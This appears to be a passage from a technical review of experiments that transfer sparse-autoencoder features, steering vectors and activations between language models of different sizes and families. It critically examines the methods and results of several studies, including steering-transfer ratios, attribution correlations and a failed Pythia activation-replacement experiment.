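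The German feature transferred almost perfectly. The Greek feature failed to transfer, but the 9B target model's own Greek vector worked on 87% of prompts, so a failed transfer doesn't mean the target lacks the feature.

Strangely, the transferred French vector worked far better than the 9B model's own, which makes scores relative to native steering misleading. Chen and colleagues divide the transferred result by the native one and limit the ratio to between 0 and 1. The French ratio, 69/9 or about 7.7, is therefore reduced to 1. That counts as a perfect transfer, slightly above German at 0.98 (83/85). Polish also gets a 1, because both vectors worked about 1% of the time. Romanian gets a 1 too, because the rule sets the ratio to 1 when only the native result is zero.

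On the rounded figures, six of the 20 languages get a perfect score when the vector comes from the 2B model, but the 9B model's own vector worked on less than 10% of prompts in each of those six. Chen and colleagues report that the ratios cluster near 0 and 1, meaning that transfer works well for some languages and poorly for others. The German and Greek results support this, but some languages score 1 only because the baseline, the 9B model's own vector, failed.

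Native steering of the 9B model may have failed for nine languages because of a mistake in the experiment. It worked on at most 9% of prompts for French, Hungarian, Italian, Lithuanian, Latvian, Dutch, Polish, Portuguese and Romanian. These languages are consecutive in the alphabetical list of tested language codes, from "fr" to "ro", and steering worked better for every language before and after them. The 2B model's own vectors worked for all nine. A fault in one batch of runs would explain this better than anything about the languages themselves, although Chen and colleagues don't discuss the pattern.

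The gap between transferred vectors and the 9B model's own vectors is much wider when these nine languages are left out. Across all 20 languages, transferred vectors worked on an average of 22% of prompts in the 9B model, compared with 32% for its own vectors. Across the other 11, the averages are 18% and 54%. In the opposite direction, where the native baseline doesn't have this problem, the averages over all 20 languages are 29% for transferred vectors and 54% for native ones.

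### Why some vectors transfer badly

Languages that were more common in OpenWebText, the stitches' training text, transferred better. OpenWebText is mostly English, so errors in mapping the directions for Greek or Czech would have added little to the training loss. This could also explain the weak probes for code and language.

It also fits Chen and colleagues' weaker results on steering Gemma's chat models to follow formatting instructions. Transferred vectors sometimes matched native ones but never did better. For some instructions they did better than no steering, but transfers from the small model to the large one were generally poor. Instructions about upper and lower case were the easiest to transfer.

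The vectors in this experiment came from the last token of each prompt, where the text contains special chat tokens. Chen and colleagues suspect the stitch handled these tokens badly because they don't occur naturally in its training text. Some vectors also came from only about 10 pairs of examples, so they were noisy before the transfer.

The practical remedy would be to fit the stitch on text that includes what the transferred features are about, such as Greek, code or chats. This should take little extra compute and would test the explanation directly, but Chen and colleagues leave it to future work.

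### Steering across model families

Sadeghi and Becker's comparison is more careful in one respect, because it compares steering vectors at the same level of disturbance to the model. They measured disturbance by how much each vector changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences. Stronger steering usually has a larger effect, but it also disturbs the model more.

At that level, transferred vectors had 44–69% of the native vector's effect for truthfulness and 65–93% for sentiment. In 11 of the 12 tests, the steering vector kept a smaller share of its effect than the probe kept of its performance. Adjusting for nearly perfect probes reduces the count to 9. Sadeghi and Becker treat the pattern as a tendency because their preset criteria left nine tests inconclusive. Some of the loss may also come from the maps, which explained 48–70% of the variance on neutral text but only 13–47% on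 the truthfulness and sentiment texts.

They also found that a transferred vector doesn't have to resemble the native one to work. The sentiment vectors from Llama and Qwen had cosine similarities of −0.02 and −0.17 (not necessarily in that order) with Gemma's own vector, yet produced about 70% of its effect. A low cosine similarity is therefore not enough reason to reject a transferred vector without testing it.

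Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues similarly reported in 2025 that learned maps can carry steering vectors between models, including for safety purposes. Sadeghi and Becker cite this work for transfers between model sizes and across families. Kim and colleagues also cite it as evidence that some pairs of models remain hard to align.

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) tested a much larger jump in model size. Reasoning models often recheck answers that are already right, and Vitenko built a vector that makes Qwen3-1.7B do this less. Vitenko then used affine maps to transfer the vector to larger Qwen3 models, up to one with 235 billion parameters. With its strength tuned separately for each model, the vector shortened responses to 400 mathematics questions by 30–35% at all four sizes tested. On competition problems, it lowered accuracy by 3–7 percentage points at every size, including the original one.

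### Measuring whether a feature keeps its role

Steering tests one direction at a time, so to compare thousands of features, Chen and colleagues estimated how much each one contributes to the model's next-token predictions. They calculated this attribution by multiplying the feature's activation by the amount each unit of activation along its decoder direction raises the score of the token that comes next. If a feature has an activation of 3 just before "Francisco" and each unit raises the score of "Francisco" by 0.5, its attribution on that token is 1.5.

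They calculated this for every token in both models and correlated the two lists. A correlation near 1 means the feature favors the right next tokens in the same places after the transfer. Most features had much higher correlations than with random SAEs, but some did not transfer, and a few seemed to reverse their effect.

This measure takes little compute but is only approximate, because it applies the final matrix directly to the decoder direction and skips the layers in between. In GPT-2 Medium, 14 of the 24 layers come after the hookpoint, and a feature may have most of its effect through them.

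### Structural and semantic features

Chen and colleagues then asked whether features for grammar transfer differently from features for meaning. For each sentence in a sample, they had a language model write five more with the same grammar and punctuation but unrelated content. "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish." They classified a feature as structural if it fired somewhere in every version of the sentence, and as semantic otherwise. A feature for the last comma in a list would be structural, and one for food would be semantic.

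On GPT-2, structural features transferred more consistently than semantic features, which tended to transfer either well or badly. The patterns in Pythia and Gemma were somewhat similar. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use much of their extra width for increasingly specific concepts, while keeping the directions for basic grammar similar.

Frequency could also explain most of the result. A feature that fires on many tokens is more likely to fire in all six versions of a sentence, whatever it represents. Chen and colleagues note that the stitch also favors frequent features. Comparing structural and semantic features that fire equally often would separate the two explanations.

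The classification is noisy as well. The rewritten sentences keep function words, so a feature that fires only on "But" counts as structural. A feature for words ending in "-bility" counts as semantic, although it seems to depend more on spelling than on meaning.

### Entropy and attention-deactivation features

Some features matter more for how they control the model's computation than for any concept they represent. Entropy features, for example, affect how confident the model is. They write a large vector in directions that the final matrix maps to almost zero, so they hardly favor any particular token. But the model rescales the activation just before that matrix, so lengthening it in one of these directions shrinks its other components. This brings the token scores closer together and makes the prediction less certain.

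Chen and colleagues found two features in GPT-2 Small with the characteristic large size and large component in the ignored directions. Both kept these properties after transfer to GPT-2 Medium, so they could play the same role in the larger model. Adding them to that model and measuring how its confidence changes would show whether they do.

Chen and colleagues tested an attention-deactivation feature more directly. Attention heads often attend to the first token when they have nothing useful to contribute, and this kind of feature pushes a head toward that idle state. They removed the feature's contribution to one head's input and measured how much attention the first token received. In both models, they found a later head that attended less to the first token without the feature, so the feature had been helping to keep that head idle.

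The same transferred feature had the opposite effect on another head in GPT-2 Medium, a result Chen and colleagues describe as somewhat mysterious. GPT-2 Medium has 224 attention heads after the hookpoint (14 layers with 16 heads each). With so many heads, even an arbitrary direction might deactivate one and activate another. Repeating the search with random directions of the same length would show how surprising the result is.

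### Continuing one model's computation in another

A stricter test is to replace a whole activation in the target model and run its remaining layers. Kim and colleagues did this with the Universal Activation Bus. They ran one model on a passage up to its middle layer and translated its activation at the last token into a second model's coordinates. They then ran the second model on the same passage, replaced its activation at the same place with the translated one, and used the remaining layers to predict the next token. They tested 1,000 passages for each pair of models and did no additional training for this task.

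The hybrids' top predictions matched the second model's 72–88% of the time, whereas the two original models agreed 59–67% of the time. The hybrids' predictions were not noticeably closer to the first model's than the second model's were.

When the receiving model was one of the four source models, its loss changed very little, by between −0.023 and +0.071 nats. OLMo was harder to write to, and its loss rose by 0.27 to 0.38 nats. Some of this increase was to be expected because the shared space is narrower than OLMo's activations.

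In one example, the models completed a sentence about which AI model they were. A hybrid that started in Llama and finished in Qwen wrote that it was Qwen. One that started in Qwen and finished in Llama wrote that it was "not an AI model" and then that it was a language model.

Only the last token's activation came from the other model in this test, so the receiving model's later layers still had a lot of help from its own activations for the rest of the passage. The translated activation must still have carried useful information, since replacing the activation with zeros did far more damage in Kim and colleagues' SAE experiments. They don't report results for a translated activation from the wrong passage. That control would show how much of the prediction depends on the details of this one activation.

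### The negative result on Pythia

Zhang and Xin tried a harder transfer, from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, and it failed. They tested whether passing the smaller model's activations to the larger one, instead of text, would help it answer multi-hop questions. Both models read the full context and question. Zhang and Xin took activations about two-thirds of the way through the smaller model, translated them with a linear map, and inserted them at the same relative depth in the larger one. They chose the layers in advance and used 396 questions, counting an answer as right if it contained the correct word or phrase.

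The map fitted well, explaining 88% of the variance in activations scaled to length 1. The table shows how the larger model performed under each condition. Results that depended on a random seed are averages of three runs.

| Change to Pythia-410M | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8% |
| Activations replaced with its own, through the same code | 8.8% |
| Text written by the smaller model instead of the context | 8.3% |
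| Translated activations added at a strength of 0.01 | 9.3% |
| Translated activations blended in at a weight of 0.3 | 4.9% |
| Replaced with translated activations, length corrected | 0.8% |
| Replaced with translated activations, length not corrected | 0.3% |
| Replaced with translated activations from other questions | 0.5% |
| Replaced with random vectors of the usual length | 0.0% |
| Replaced with zeros | 0.3% |

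The second row shows that the code for inserting activations did not cause the damage. Correcting the vectors' length helped little, so most of the damage came from their direction or how they varied across tokens.

Adding the translated activations at low strength made no reliable difference. The gain was 0.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 1.3). If the strength of 0.01 applied to vectors of uncorrected length, they were about 8,000 times shorter than the model's own activations, so any effect would be surprising.

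Zhang and Xin take the poor result with activations from other questions as a sign that it matters which question an activation comes from. This doesn't follow, because activations from the right question did about as badly. The scores are so low that they differ by only one or two questions.

The experiment was also unlikely to show a benefit, because the larger model had already processed everything the smaller one had. Even text from the smaller model didn't help. The result is stronger evidence that full replacement did damage than that models can't usefully share activations.

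### Why the two results differ

The two experiments replaced different amounts of the receiving model's computation. Chen and colleagues' hybrids, which start the computation in one model and finish it in another, replace an amount between those two.

| | Kim and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Zhang and Xin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations replaced | Last token only | Every token | Every token of the prompt |
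| Map fitted to | Standardized and whitened activations, later restored to normal scale | Ordinary activations | Activations scaled to length 1 |
| Task | Predict the next token | Predict the next token | Write an answer of up to 64 tokens |
| Result | 72–88% agreement with the receiving model | 0.01 to 0.76 nats worse than the small model alone, going from small to large | Right answers fell from 8.8% to under 1% |

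Chen and colleagues' Pythia hybrid could still predict text, which suggests that neither replacing every token nor using an affine map on small Pythia models prevents this by itself.

The way Zhang and Xin fitted their map is a more likely cause. Scaling every activation to length 1 removes differences in length between tokens, and the first token in a text often has a very large activation that later attention heads rely on. If the length correction didn't restore those differences, their loss could have badly disrupted the model. The task was also more sensitive to errors, because one wrong token can spoil the rest of a generated answer. Fitting the map to unscaled activations and measuring next-token loss on the same pair of models would separate these explanations.

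Zhang and Xin instead conclude that a map's training should take into account whether the receiving model can use its output, as well as how closely that output matches its target. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) describes a trained translator between the key-value caches of two frozen models, which store what attention needs from earlier tokens. The translator adds a correction to the receiving model's cache before that model answers. This keeps the receiving model's own information in place, which should be safer than replacing it.

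That approach makes sense for communication between models, but it is riskier for transferring SAE features. A translator trained to produce good answers can learn any signal that the receiving model responds to, even if neither model normally represents the information that way. For features, it would be better to use the receiving model to test the map after fitting it, by inserting the mapped activations with the map held fixed and measuring how much worse the model's predictions get.
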